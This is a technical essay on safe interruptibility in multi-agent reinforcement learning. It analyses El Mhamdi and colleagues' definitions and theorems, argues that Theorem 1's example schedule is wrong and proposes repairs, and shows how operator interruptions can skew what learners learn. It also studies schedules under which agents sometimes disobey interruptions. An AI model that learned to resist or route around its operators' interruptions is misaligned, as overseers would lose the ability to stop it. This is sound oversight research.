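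Orseau and Armstrong's weaker property also concerns an average gap over time, so a version for potential games could use the same form. It would have to accept any equilibrium, since a potential game can have several. The same applies to weakly acyclic games, a broader class in which agents can always reach an equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time in some order. Arslan and Yüksel gave the first convergence proof for independent learners in these games in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015), before El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that most algorithms lack such guarantees.

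An optimality-based definition is therefore most promising for zero-sum games and teams, where everyone can agree on what counts as success. Elsewhere, the one-step definition has the advantage of applying to any Markov game and to algorithms with no known convergence proof.

### How the two definitions are related

For a single agent, where both definitions apply, neither dynamic safe interruptibility nor the original property implies the other. A conference reviewer of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues had asked whether either did. The following table assumes enough exploration and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.

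| Single learner | Dynamic property | Original property |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes | yes |
| Safe Sarsa | yes | yes |
| Sarsa | no | no |
| Agent that never updates | yes | no |
| Q-learning with step sizes that depend on θ | no | yes |

An agent that never changes its Q-values but sometimes makes random moves meets both conditions without learning anything. It meets the first because it keeps trying every action, and the second because its next Q-values always equal its current ones, whatever θ is. If the warehouse robot starts with a value of 0.5 for sorting boxes and 0 for going outside, it will sort boxes forever and earn 0.6 per job, when it could earn 1 in the task without interruptions. It therefore lacks the property that Orseau and Armstrong defined.

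For the opposite case, take a Q-learner and let its learning rate depend on θ:

α = (1 + θ) / (2n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state, including the present one. The learning rate always lies between 1/(2n) and 1/n, so the learning rates sum to infinity and their squares sum to a finite number, as Orseau and Armstrong's convergence theorem requires. The agent therefore converges to the optimal Q-values and is safely interruptible in the original sense.

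But it fails the dynamic test. Suppose n is 5, the old estimate is 2 and the target is 3.7. The learning rate is 0.1 if θ is 0 and 0.15 if θ is 0.5, which gives new estimates of 2.17 and 2.255 respectively. The effect of θ disappears in the long run, but the second condition allows no effect at any step.

(This comparison holds n fixed, and the second condition has to be read in the same way. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave the learning rate out of their notation. Interruptions affect how often an agent has tried each action, so if n could vary with θ, even ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n would fail.)

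The two definitions give different results because the original one concerns the end of learning, while the dynamic one concerns each step. The dynamic property preserves whatever an algorithm would learn from a given experience, which is valuable only if the algorithm learns something useful. Q-learning has both properties because its updates are correct and, for a single agent, enough correct updates lead to the optimum.

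In most games with several agents, there is no definite answer to whether independent learners might have the dynamic property without the original one, because the original definition requires an optimal policy for comparison.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The second condition takes the current Q-values as given, so it does not limit how interruptions have shaped those values by affecting which experiences the agents had earlier. An operator can therefore still steer the agents towards one of several equilibria.

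For example, suppose two joint-action learners play the matching game with all Q-values starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. If an operator forces both agents to play 1 ten times in a row, the value of (1, 1) rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, while the value of (0, 0) stays at 0. Both agents then prefer (1, 1) and will probably keep playing it after the operator leaves. Each of the ten updates is the same one the agents would have made after that joint action without an operator. If the operator had forced them to play 0 instead, they would have settled on (0, 0).

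A definition that prohibited this influence would be too strict, because interruptions are meant to change what happens. Adam's braking is useful only if it leads the cars to different states than they would otherwise have visited.

The choice of equilibrium does not matter in the matching game, because both equilibria give a payoff of 1. In other games, however, Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that a poor equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even in a team, where all agents have the same interests.

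Research on learning without interruptions suggests that small details of how agents learn can determine which equilibrium they reach. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn in batches and then move the Q-values they act on part of the way towards the newly learned ones. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where players remember the previous round, the possible equilibria include permanent defection and Grim Trigger, a strategy of cooperating until somebody defects. The size of the move doesn't change which strategies are equilibria, but it changes how many starting points lead to each. Smaller moves can favour either cooperation or defection, depending on the differences between the Q-values. Interruptions that satisfy the dynamic definition plausibly have a similar effect, because they don't change the fixed points but do change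 how quickly some Q-values move relative to others.

Interruptions may also affect which equilibrium agents reach, because they limit exploration. In the model that Wang and Wu (2026) analyse in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, players explore less when they are doing well, so the least satisfied player is the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement. In the long run, the group settles on approximate equilibria that are as good as possible for that player. Designers can favour a player by making it explore more at a given payoff. An interrupted agent must follow π_INT and cannot try anything else, so if interruptions mostly affect one agent, the group may settle on an equilibrium that suits the others better.

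Designers who care about the outcome could try to select the equilibrium. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), agents try joint strategies at random and each broadcasts one bit, "content" or "discontent". An agent can signal "content" only if it could not do much better by deviating, and the higher its reward, the more likely it is to send that signal. The agents then adopt the joint strategy under which they all signalled "content" most often.

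This method relies on the agents trying all joint strategies equally often, which interruptions could prevent. Suppose two equilibria differ by 1 in total welfare, and the designers have set the method's parameter so that everyone is content ten times as often per trial under the better one. If interruptions caused the agents to try the worse equilibrium more than ten times as often as the better one, the worse one would have the higher count, even though every agent had signalled correctly.

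## Exploring while being interrupted at every step

The first condition of dynamic safe interruptibility requires the agents to keep taking every joint action in every state, forever. An operator can obstruct this by forcing the agents into the actions they already prefer. The worst such operator tries to interrupt all m agents at every step. An agent then takes a disfavoured action only if it disobeys, explores and happens to pick that action. An ε-greedy agent picks each action other than its favourite with probability ε divided by the number of actions, as *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. For an agent with k actions, the probability of taking a particular disfavoured action is therefore

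(1 − θ) × ε / k

If the agents obey interruptions and explore independently of one another, the probability of a joint action that all of them disfavour is the product of the m agents' individual probabilities. This product shrinks towards zero as θ rises to 1 and ε falls to 0, and the joint action keeps recurring only if it shrinks slowly enough.

### How slowly the probability must shrink

By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, how often the agents take the joint action in a state depends on the sum of its probabilities over successive visits. If the sum is finite, the agents almost surely take the joint action only finitely many times. If the sum is infinite, they take it infinitely often. Probabilities of 1/n on the nth visit are large enough because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but probabilities of 1/n² are too small because they add up to only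 π²/6, or about 1.64.

The second half of the lemma, in its textbook form, requires independent events. The events are not independent when agents are learning, because what happens on one visit changes the Q-values and so the choices on the next. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) uses an extended version in which each probability is conditional on the history so far.

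They also show that an agent visits every state infinitely often if it takes every action infinitely often in each state it visits infinitely often. Suppose the agent eventually stayed within a smaller set of states. Since every state can be reached from every other, some action in the set leads out of it with positive probability. The agent would take that action infinitely often and keep leaving the set, which contradicts the assumption.

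For one agent without interruptions, Singh and colleagues prove that ε = c/n is enough, where n counts visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Interruptions multiply the probability of exploring by 1 − θ, so exploration has to fade more slowly. Orseau and Armstrong divide the available 1/n equally between the two factors:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

The product of ε and 1 − θ is then cc′/n, whose sum over n is infinite. With both constants equal to 1, an agent that has visited a state 10,000 times explores 1 per cent of the time in that state and disobeys interruptions there 1 per cent of the time.

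### An error in Theorem 1

El Mhamdi and colleagues call an exploration schedule compatible with interruptions if ε falls to 0 and some θ rising to 1 still lets the agents explore forever. Their Theorem 1 states that two schedules are compatible, and gives an example of a suitable θ for each:

- ε = c/n^(1/m), with θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m)
- ε = c/log t, with θ = 1 − c′/log t

Here t is the time step, log is the natural logarithm, and both constants are greater than 0 and at most 1. The theorem holds regardless of how the agents update their Q-values.

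The θ given for the first schedule does not work. All m agents must explore and disobey at once, so the joint probability is the product of ε^m and (1 − θ)^m. The m-th roots in the schedule make each factor a constant divided by n, so the product is proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum. The proof in the appendix mistakenly gives the product as a constant divided by n, which would have an infinite sum. The conference version has the same m-th roots. The problem is also visible when m = 1, where the formulas give ε = c/n and θ = 1 − c′/n instead of Orseau and Armstrong's square roots.

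A small game shows the failure. Two agents each earn 1 for playing 1 and nothing for playing 0, whatever the other does. Both start out preferring 1 and never have a reason to change, and an operator tries to force both to play 1 at every step. On visit n, the probability of (0, 0) is

(½ × c/√n × c′/√n)² = (cc′)² / (4n²)

Over all visits, the expected number of times the pair plays (0, 0) is (cc′)² × π²/24, which is less than 0.42.

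Each agent still plays 0 infinitely often, because its own probability of doing so is cc′/(2n). For two agents, the printed rates are the same as those Orseau and Armstrong use for a single agent. These rates ensure that each agent keeps repeating all of its own actions, but not that every combination of actions recurs. More generally, the probability that a given set of j of the m agents all depart from their preferred actions at once is proportional to n^(−2j/m). Against this operator, the printed schedule therefore guarantees infinite repetition only for joint actions in which at most half of the agents depart from their preferred actions.

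This could cost the agents a better outcome. Change the matching game so that (0, 0) pays 2 while (1, 1) still pays 1. Two joint-action learners start with the correct value for (1, 1) and a value of 0 for everything else, and the operator again tries to force both to play 1. With c = c′ = 1, the probability that they never try (0, 0) is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/16) × (1 − 1/36) × … = 2/π

or about 64 per cent. In that case they never find out that (0, 0) pays more, although every update they make is correct.

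A conference reviewer found the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues mostly technically correct, but said that the level of formalism made the appendix harder to check and that they could not be fully confident in the results.

### Repairing the schedule

Two changes each restore an infinite sum. One is to use 2m-th roots for both factors:

ε = c/n^(1/(2m)) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/(2m))

The joint probability is then proportional to 1/n, and with one agent the formulas reduce to Orseau and Armstrong's. The other keeps the printed ε and slows down θ:

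ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/(log n)^(1/m)

This makes the joint probability proportional to 1/(n log n), which also has an infinite sum, though an extremely slow one. (For the first two visits, θ can simply be 0.)

The second repair shows that the printed ε is compatible with interruptions, so the theorem's main claim holds and only its example of θ is wrong. The paper's later theorems assume only that ε is compatible, so the error does not affect them.

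The two repairs lead to different amounts of exploration and disobedience. After a million visits, with two agents and both constants equal to 1, the first repair, which uses 2m-th roots, makes each agent explore 3.2 per cent of the time and disobey interruptions 3.2 per cent of the time. Under the second, each agent explores only 0.1 per cent of the time but disobeys 27 per cent of the time. A designer who wants agents to obey interruptions would presumably choose the first.

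Orseau and Armstrong faced the same tradeoff with their idealised agent. With its original exploration rate of 1/t, θ could have risen only as 1 − 1/log(log t). They considered this unsatisfyingly slow, so they made the agent explore more often. They left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantees. Åslund and colleagues show that it can if exploration never fades out, in which case θ = 1 − c′/n is enough for one agent. By the same reasoning, m agents with a constant ε could use the θ printed in Theorem 1. Two agents would then reach 99 per cent obedience after 10,000 visits to a state, compared with 100 million under the 2m-th roots.

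The definition of dynamic safe interruptibility allows a constant ε, although Theorem 1 does not cover this case. A constant ε has the drawback that agents never stop making random moves. Singh and colleagues make the general point that agents that keep exploring can keep adapting, but their behaviour never becomes fully optimal. Some random moves are also dangerous. Åslund and colleagues reject plain ε-greedy exploration because, with a constant ε, an agent near a cliff would always have some chance of stepping off.

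### Why the logarithmic schedule works

The second schedule in Theorem 1 is sound. It depends only on time, so the agents don't have to count visits to each state, but proving it sound requires showing that they reach every state often enough before exploration fades.

Suppose that agents who choose their actions well can get from any state to any other within M steps on average. By Markov's inequality, they arrive within 2M steps with probability at least one half. If there is an attempt to interrupt them at every step, they make these choices only if, on each step, all of them disobey, explore, and happen to pick the right actions. They must then do so once more to take the desired joint action. Each step multiplies the probability by (cc′)^m / (log t)^(2m) and by a constant for picking the right actions. The whole sequence therefore has a probability of at least a constant divided by a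 fixed power of log t.

The power can be large (84 with two agents and M = 10), but any fixed power of log t eventually grows more slowly than t. The probabilities therefore eventually exceed 1/t, and their sum is infinite. The appendix omits part of the constant for picking the right actions, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

### What exploration costs

An infinite sum guarantees that a joint action will recur, but not that it will recur soon enough to be useful. Suppose each agent has two actions and both constants are 1. At step one million, log t is about 13.8, so each agent explores with probability 0.072 and disobeys an interruption with the same probability. The table uses these rates to give the average number of steps between trials of a joint action that every agent disfavours.

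| Agents | Operator never interrupts | Operator always tries to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 382 |
| 2 | 763 | 146,000 |
| 3 | 21,000 | 56 million |
| 5 | 16 million | 8 trillion |

These figures apply only when the agents are already in the right state. By then the rates have also been falling for a million steps, and they continue to fall.

The agents explore even less under the 2m-th roots. In a game with one state, two agents would try (0, 0) about 3.6 times on average in the first million visits. They would need about 10¹⁷ visits for the expected number of tries to reach ten, because the sum of 1/n grows only as the logarithm of n. *MESA* (2024) proves a related result for a two-player coordination game without interruptions, in which the agents fit a quadratic function to the joint rewards. If ε is fixed, the minimum number of steps needed to find the best joint action grows in proportion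 to the number of joint actions, but if ε = 1/t, it grows exponentially.

Slow schedules also make the override less reliable. At step one million of the logarithmic schedule, if five agents were ordered to stop, at least one would still fail to do so 31 per cent of the time. For each agent to stop when ordered 99 per cent of the time, log t would have to reach 100, which takes more than 10⁴³ steps.

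Much of the delay arises because the agents must disobey and explore independently. If they shared random draws, so that they all disobeyed together and all explored together, a disfavoured joint action would occur about once in 763 steps with two agents and once in 6,100 with five. Each agent would still obey and explore as often as before. But this requires coordination that decentralized agents may not have, and it would change what independent learners observe, because each agent would explore only when the others did.

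El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that their rates are very slow, but reply that they are meant for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step. They say this should not happen in practice, and that designers could then use faster rates. The numbers partly support this. If the operator calls for interruptions on a randomly chosen tenth of the steps, five agents try a disfavoured joint action about once in 18 million steps instead of once in 8 trillion. The m-th roots printed in Theorem 1 would then be adequate too, because the exploration probabilities on the uninterrupted steps alone sum to infinity. But one trial in 18 million steps is still slow, almost entirely because five agents must explore at once.

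The reply also depends on how the interruptions are spread across states. An operator may interrupt rarely overall but do so every time in a particular state, as with the warehouse robot in the wet yard. Suppose a group of factory robots must all stop whenever a person walks in. Even if that seldom happens, the worst-case rates apply whenever someone is there, and the theory requires all the robots to sometimes disobey together in that situation.

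Another conference reviewer asked for simulations showing how far the agents would outperform the worst case in practice, but the published paper contains none. It suggests that agents could compensate for the extra exploration by storing past experiences and learning from them repeatedly. This would let them learn more from each rare trial, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for the first one.

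## Joint-action learners: agents that see each other's actions

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that joint-action learners with a neutral learning rule have dynamic safe interruptibility whenever their exploration rate is compatible with interruptions. The compatible exploration rate satisfies the first condition of the definition, and for joint-action learners, a neutral learning rule is enough to satisfy the second. The theorem assumes that at the end of each step, every agent knows exactly which actions all the agents carried out.

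### Why the values do not depend on θ

To prove the second condition, take any agent and suppose we know everyone's current Q-values Q, the state s and the joint action a. The agent updates only its entry for a in s. The new value depends on the reward r and the next state s′, so the probability that it equals some number q is a sum over all possible outcomes:

P(new value = q | Q, s, a, θ) = Σ P(new value = q | Q, s, a, r, s′, θ) × P(r, s′ | Q, s, a, θ)

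θ appears in both factors on the right, and it makes no difference to either. In the first factor, we already know everything that the update formula uses, and the formula of a neutral rule does not contain θ. For Q-learning, this factor is simply 1 if the outcome produces q and 0 if it does not.

The second factor is the probability of each reward and next state given the joint action. An interruption can change which joint action the agents take, but the rules of the game determine this probability whether an agent chose its action or an operator forced it. The sum is therefore the same for every θ. The agent's other entries do not change on this step, so the result holds for its whole table.

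(A conference reviewer of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues found a missing index and a misprinted symbol in this proof. Neither affects the argument.)

The matching game illustrates the theorem. Suppose both agents are still choosing at random, all Q-values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and an operator tries to make b play 1 at every step. Then b plays 1 half the time if θ is 0, and with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if θ is 0.8. The table shows a's Q-values after 200 steps if each joint action occurs exactly as often as expected.

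| Joint action (a, b) | Trials, θ = 0 | Q-value, θ = 0 | Trials, θ = 0.8 | Q-value, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50 | 0.995 | 10 | 0.651 |
| (0, 1) | 50 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 50 | 0.995 | 90 | 1.000 |

The estimated value of (0, 0) is lower under interruption only because the agents have tried it less often. Each trial changes the estimate from v to 0.9v + 0.1, whatever θ is. After 1,000 interrupted steps, the agents have also tried (0, 0) 50 times, and its estimated value is 0.995 too.

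With one agent, the joint action is that agent's own action. This gives Corollary 2.1, which states that a single agent with a neutral rule and a compatible exploration rate has dynamic safe interruptibility. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that a group of joint-action learners has the property if each member has it.

This is true of the updates but not of exploration. Suppose an agent explores at a rate of ε = 1/n^(3/4) on its nth visit to a state. By itself, it has the property, for example with θ = 1 − 1/n^(1/4). But if two such agents both prefer action 1, they play (0, 0) on the nth visit with probability 1/(4n^(3/2)), even without interruptions, so they play it only about 0.65 times on average, however long they continue. Theorem 2 avoids this problem by requiring an exploration rate that works for the whole group.

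### Choosing an action

Even with a perfect Q-table, agent a still needs a way to choose its action. In the matching game, the joint actions (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a value of 1, but agent a chooses only its own action in each pair. El Mhamdi and colleagues don't specify how agents should choose. They suggest that in a team with a single equilibrium, each agent can take the action with the highest Q-value. If several joint actions are equally good, the agents need some way to coordinate.

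One way is to predict what the other agents will do. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared independent learners with joint-action learners that do this. Each joint-action learner counts how often every partner has played each action, and treats the observed frequencies as the partner's current policy. Game theorists call this fictitious play. The learner then rates each of its own actions by a weighted average of Q-values:

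EV(aᵢ) = Σ Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π Prⱼ(aⱼ)

The sum runs over all combinations of the partners' actions, and Prⱼ(aⱼ) is the fraction of past steps on which partner j played aⱼ. The learner uses these averages just as an independent learner uses its Q-values.

Interruptions affect the averages by changing how often b plays each action. If the operator's interruptions make b play 1 on 90 per cent of steps, a rates playing 1 at 0.9 and playing 0 at 0.1, although its Q-values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both approaching 1. An independent learner would arrive at the same two ratings. Claus and Boutilier use this comparison to explain why their joint-action learners coordinated only slightly better than independent ones in a similar game. The joint-action learners had more information, but they reduced it to roughly the same ratings before choosing an action.

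This can reduce the agents' reward even when their tables are correct. Suppose (0, 0) gives a reward of 2 instead of 1, and both agents have learned this. While b plays 1 on 90 per cent of steps, a values playing 0 at only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so it plays 1. When the operator leaves, b has mostly seen a play 1, so b keeps playing 1. The agents miss the better joint action because neither expects the other to play 0.

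The effect can last a long time. If b played 1 on 900 of the first 1,000 steps, it would then have to play 0 more than 800 times in a row before agent a preferred 0 in the ordinary matching game. Claus and Boutilier saw such delays in experiments when one agent changed its action and its partner was slow to follow, and they report that counting only recent steps helped. With a window of 100 steps, agent a would switch after b had played 0 about 45 times in a row. But a short window also makes an agent adapt faster to interruptions when they begin.

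### Predictions about Adam's car

For the two cars, the outcome depends on how Bob's car makes its predictions. With the rewards used earlier, and with Adam's car either driving on or braking, a joint-action learner in Bob's car would learn these values:

| Bob's car | Adam's car drives on | Adam's car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 1 | 0.2 |
| Follows closely | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Keeping a distance is better by 0.3 in both columns, so Bob's car will always keep its distance if it uses a single overall frequency for Adam's braking, as in Claus and Boutilier's formula. But that formula wrongly assumes that Adam's braking doesn't depend on how close Bob's car is. Claus and Boutilier call the assumption that agents' choices are uncorrelated less reasonable than the rest of their model.

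Suppose an engineer corrects this by having the car record a separate braking frequency for each following distance. If Adam brakes on half the steps when the car keeps its distance and never when it follows closely, the car now rates keeping its distance at 0.6 and following closely at 0.7. It therefore tailgates, as an independent learner would. The car's four Q-values are correct and independent of θ, as Theorem 2 guarantees, but it tailgates because it predicts Adam's braking more accurately.

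In games with several states, predictions can also affect the Q-values. The target of an update then includes the value of the next state, and a learner can calculate that value from its predictions, as Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

V(s′) = max Σ Pr(s′, a₋ᵢ) × Q(s′, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

Here the maximum is over the learner's own actions. Suppose a can either take a reward of 0.6 and stop, or move on to a single round of the matching game, with γ = 0.9. If b has played both actions equally often, the round is worth 0.5 and moving on is worth 0.45. If interruptions have made b play 1 on 90 per cent of steps, the round is worth 0.9 and moving on is worth 0.81. Because the interruptions change what a learns from moving on, a does not have a neutral rule and Theorem 2 does not apply. Ordinary Q-learning avoids the problem by taking the maximum over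 all joint actions, which amounts to assuming that b will cooperate.

### Extending the second condition

El Mhamdi and colleagues recognize that predicting other agents' strategies makes an agent's choices depend on interruptions. They propose extending their definition so that every quantity the policy depends on must satisfy the second condition. Another conference reviewer had asked for guidance on proving results about such learners.

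Taken literally, the extension does not exclude Claus and Boutilier's learners. The second condition requires each update to be independent of θ given the current values, the state and the joint action. Suppose agent a has counted 900 ones and 100 zeros from agent b. If the joint action shows that b has just played 1, the new counts are 901 and 100, whatever θ is. The counts therefore satisfy the condition, even though they reflect every interruption of b.

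The same test works for Q-values because a Q-value estimates what follows from a joint action, which does not depend on how often the agents take that action. A count of b's actions, however, measures how often b takes each one. To exclude such counts, the condition would have to test predictions without taking the partner's action as known. If b otherwise plays at random, a's count of ones increases with probability 0.5 + 0.5θ, which depends on θ, so the count would fail this new test. The Q-values would still need the original test, because which entry a updates also depends on b's action.

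This stricter condition would also affect Hyper-Q, the algorithm in Tesauro's *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, which El Mhamdi and colleagues cite as an example of anticipating an opponent. Hyper-Q estimates the probabilities with which other agents choose their actions, and learns how good its own probabilities are in response. One version moves its estimate 0.5 per cent of the way towards each new observation. If it starts by expecting b to play action 1 half the time and b does so 90 per cent of the time, its estimate passes 0.8 after about 277 steps. In tests on rock-paper-scissors, Hyper-Q won more than it lost by exploiting the way its opponents adapted. It would presumably find patterns in their interruptions too.

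### Minimax-Q and Nash-Q

Agents can also choose without relying on past behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues name two neutral rules for games in which agents do not cooperate, minimax-Q and Nash-Q, but say that both require each agent to know the others' Q-values.

This is not true of minimax-Q, which comes from Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It is designed for two-player zero-sum games. The learner keeps one table, Q(s, a, o), where o is the opponent's action, and chooses the probabilities π that give it the best average reward against the worst possible opponent:

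V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

The learner has to observe its own rewards and the opponent's actions, but it never needs the opponent's table. In a zero-sum game, it can obtain the opponent's rewards by negating its own.

In the conference version of their paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues call minimax "a good candidate" for choosing actions, because it does not depend on other agents' behaviour. In the zero-sum version of the matching game, where a wins 1 from b if their choices match, minimax-Q leads a to play each action half the time, even if an operator always forces b to play 1. With fictitious play, a would play 1 almost all the time. With minimax-Q, a therefore wins only half the rounds while the interruptions last, but b cannot take advantage of a when they stop.

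Littman's experiments with a simple soccer game show the strength of this approach and one limit. Littman trained four players for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, and then trained a challenger to beat each one. The minimax-Q players won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of games against their challengers, while the Q-learning players won none.

Against a hand-written program, a minimax-Q player trained against random moves won 48.1 per cent of games, and one trained against another minimax-Q learner won 53.7 per cent. In theory, the training opponent should make no difference in the end. Littman attributes such differences to incomplete learning, since a strong opponent leads the learner to practise in more important parts of the game. Interruptions can also change which states an agent practises in.

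Minimax works poorly for agents on the same team. In the matching game, either action earns 0 in the worst case, so an agent that can't randomize has no reason to prefer one. An agent that can randomize chooses each action with probability one half, so two such agents match only half the time, when they could match every time. Littman left cooperation out of the setting, and Shoham and colleagues consider minimax-Q poorly motivated outside zero-sum games. Minimax-Q does solve the simple version of the two-car example, because keeping a distance is better whatever Adam's car does.

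Nash-Q treats the Q-values of all the agents as the payoffs of a game and finds a Nash equilibrium of that game, so each agent needs the others' Q-values, but it can estimate them itself. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (Hu, 1998) describes a two-player version in which each learner keeps a second table for the other agent and updates it from the actions and rewards it observes. The learner must therefore see the other agent's rewards, which Theorem 2 does not assume, but it does not need access to the other agent's table. The proof of the theorem carries over to the second table because the other agent's reward also depends only on the state and the joint action.

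If a game has several equilibria, Nash-Q agents still have to choose between them. The matching game has three: both agents play 0, both play 1, or both choose at random. Shoham and colleagues object that agents would need an oracle to tell them which equilibrium to play. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested the method on two grid games. It always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

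Claus and Boutilier also tried an optimistic method, which rates each action by the best joint action it could be part of. This method doesn't predict the partner's actions, so it is unaffected by how often an operator interrupts the partner. It did badly in a game with two equally good equilibria and a penalty for mixing them up, because neither agent could take account of what the other was likely to do. When the agents weighted the optimistic ratings by the observed frequencies of their partner's actions, they reached a best equilibrium every time. These frequencies allowed the agents to coordinate in that game, but interruptions can distort them.

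A fixed convention, such as choosing the lowest-numbered action in a tie, would let the agents coordinate without this information. But El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that joint-action learners cannot agree on a strategy, because if they did, the group could act as a single centralized system.

### What joint-action learning requires

Joint-action learners need large tables. Littman's soccer game has two players on a grid of 20 squares, with five actions each. The players' positions and possession of the ball define 760 states, so a joint-action learner needs 19,000 entries and an independent learner needs 3,800. Adding a third player on the same grid would increase the number of states to 20,520. A joint-action learner would then need about 2.6 million entries, compared with about 103,000 for an independent learner. The agents also have to keep trying all of these joint actions.

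The requirement to observe every action exactly is just as demanding. Claus and Boutilier call this assumption often unrealistic and mention a more general model in which agents receive only imperfect signals of the joint action. Even a few errors would undermine Theorem 2. Suppose agent a misreads b's action one time in ten in the matching game. If b plays both actions equally often, 90 per cent of the steps that agent a records as (0, 0) are real matches, so its estimate for (0, 0) settles at 0.9. If interruptions make b play 1 on 90 per cent of steps, agent a records 0 as often when b played 1 as when b played 0. Only half of the recorded (0, 0) steps are then real matches, and the estimate falls to 0.5.

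## Independent learners: how interruptions break coordination

An independent learner does not need the large tables of a joint-action learner or perfect observation of the other agents' actions, but the guarantee of Theorem 2 does not apply to it. Theorem 3 of El Mhamdi and colleagues states that independent Q-learners do not have dynamic safe interruptibility, even with a neutral learning rule and an exploration rate compatible with interruptions. The proof is a counterexample in the matching game.

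An independent learner's Q-values average over what the other agents do, so interrupting those agents changes the values themselves, not just how often the learner updates them.

### Theorem 3 in the matching game

Suppose an operator tries to interrupt both agents at every step, forcing a to play 0 and b to play 1. Suppose also that b prefers 1. It then plays 0 only if it disobeys, explores and happens to draw 0, which has probability

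(1 − θ) × ε / 2

If a plays 0, this is also the probability that the two match and a's estimate for 0 goes up. The table uses ε = 0.2, a learning rate of 0.1 and a current estimate of 0.5.

| θ | Estimate rises to 0.55 | Estimate falls to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The Q-values and a's own action are the same in all three rows, but the distribution of the next estimate depends on θ. This violates the second condition and proves the theorem. Because the condition takes a's action as given, the dependence comes from interruptions of another agent, not of a, as in the example of Bob's car.

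The argument also applies beyond Q-learning. Because θ changes the probability of a reward, any independent learner fails the test in this situation if its next estimate depends on whether a has just earned 0 or 1.

### What the agents learn in the long run

Without interruptions, two independent learners in the matching game settle on the same action. Under this operator, however, even if b prefers 0, it plays 1 whenever it obeys, and with probability 0.1 when it does not. For a, playing 1 is then worth

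θ + (1 − θ) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9θ

and playing 0 is worth the rest, 0.9 − 0.9θ. At θ = 0.9, a learns that 1 pays 0.91 and 0 pays only 0.09. The game is symmetric, so b learns that 0 pays 0.91 and 1 pays 0.09. Each agent comes to prefer the action that the operator forces on the other.

This pair of opposite preferences is stable only when 0.1 + 0.9θ is greater than 0.5, so θ must be above 4/9 (about 0.44). Below that value, the agents can settle on either 0 or 1 together. Above it, neither agreement is stable. If both agents preferred 1, for example, agent b would still see agent a play 0 most of the time and would switch to 0. Interruptions have therefore created a fixed point that is impossible at θ = 0 and removed the two good ones.

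Both agents' estimates are accurate. Agent a earns 0.91 on average when it plays 1, but it rarely gets to do so, and the two agents match on only 16 per cent of steps. When the interruptions stop, agent a prefers 1 and agent b prefers 0, so they match only when exactly one of them makes an exploratory switch, which happens on 18 per cent of steps. If they preferred the same action, they would match on 82 per cent.

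Relearning can be difficult because both agents receive the same low rewards. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, 22 mismatches in a row lower each agent's estimate for its preferred action from 0.91 to just below 0.09. Both agents then switch actions on the same step and mismatch again. They keep switching together until a random move breaks the symmetry.

Exploration at ε = 0.2 soon produces such a move, but plain averages change much more slowly than estimates with a fixed learning rate. Suppose θ stayed at 0.9 for 10,000 steps with these preferences. Agent a has then tried action 0 about 9,100 times and action 1 only about 900 times. Matches on 0 and on 1 are equally common both during and after the interruptions, so the two estimates become equal only when a has tried both actions equally often. That takes about 10,000 more steps, roughly as long as the interruptions lasted.

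### Is convergence to an equilibrium lost?

El Mhamdi and colleagues also conclude from Theorem 3 that interruptions destroy even a weak form of convergence, in which the Q-values of independent learners do not converge but the agents play an equilibrium with probability 1 in the limit. They credit Claus and Boutilier with showing that this weak convergence occurs in simple games.

The account is slightly off. Claus and Boutilier say that convergence of the Q-values is not guaranteed. In their own version of the matching game, where a match pays 10, they report that the values tended to 10 for the actions the agents settled on and to 0 for the others. Their theorem does say that the agents almost surely end up playing an equilibrium, and they support it with an informal argument. It has four conditions:

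- The learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.
- Every agent keeps trying all its actions.
- Every action always has a positive probability.
- The probability that an agent acts against its own estimates falls to zero.

Interruptions break the last condition. In the example, agent a prefers action 1 and the operator makes it play action 0, so the probability that a acts against its estimates rises towards 1. The disturbance that agents cause one another by exploring fades, but the disturbance from interruptions grows as θ rises.

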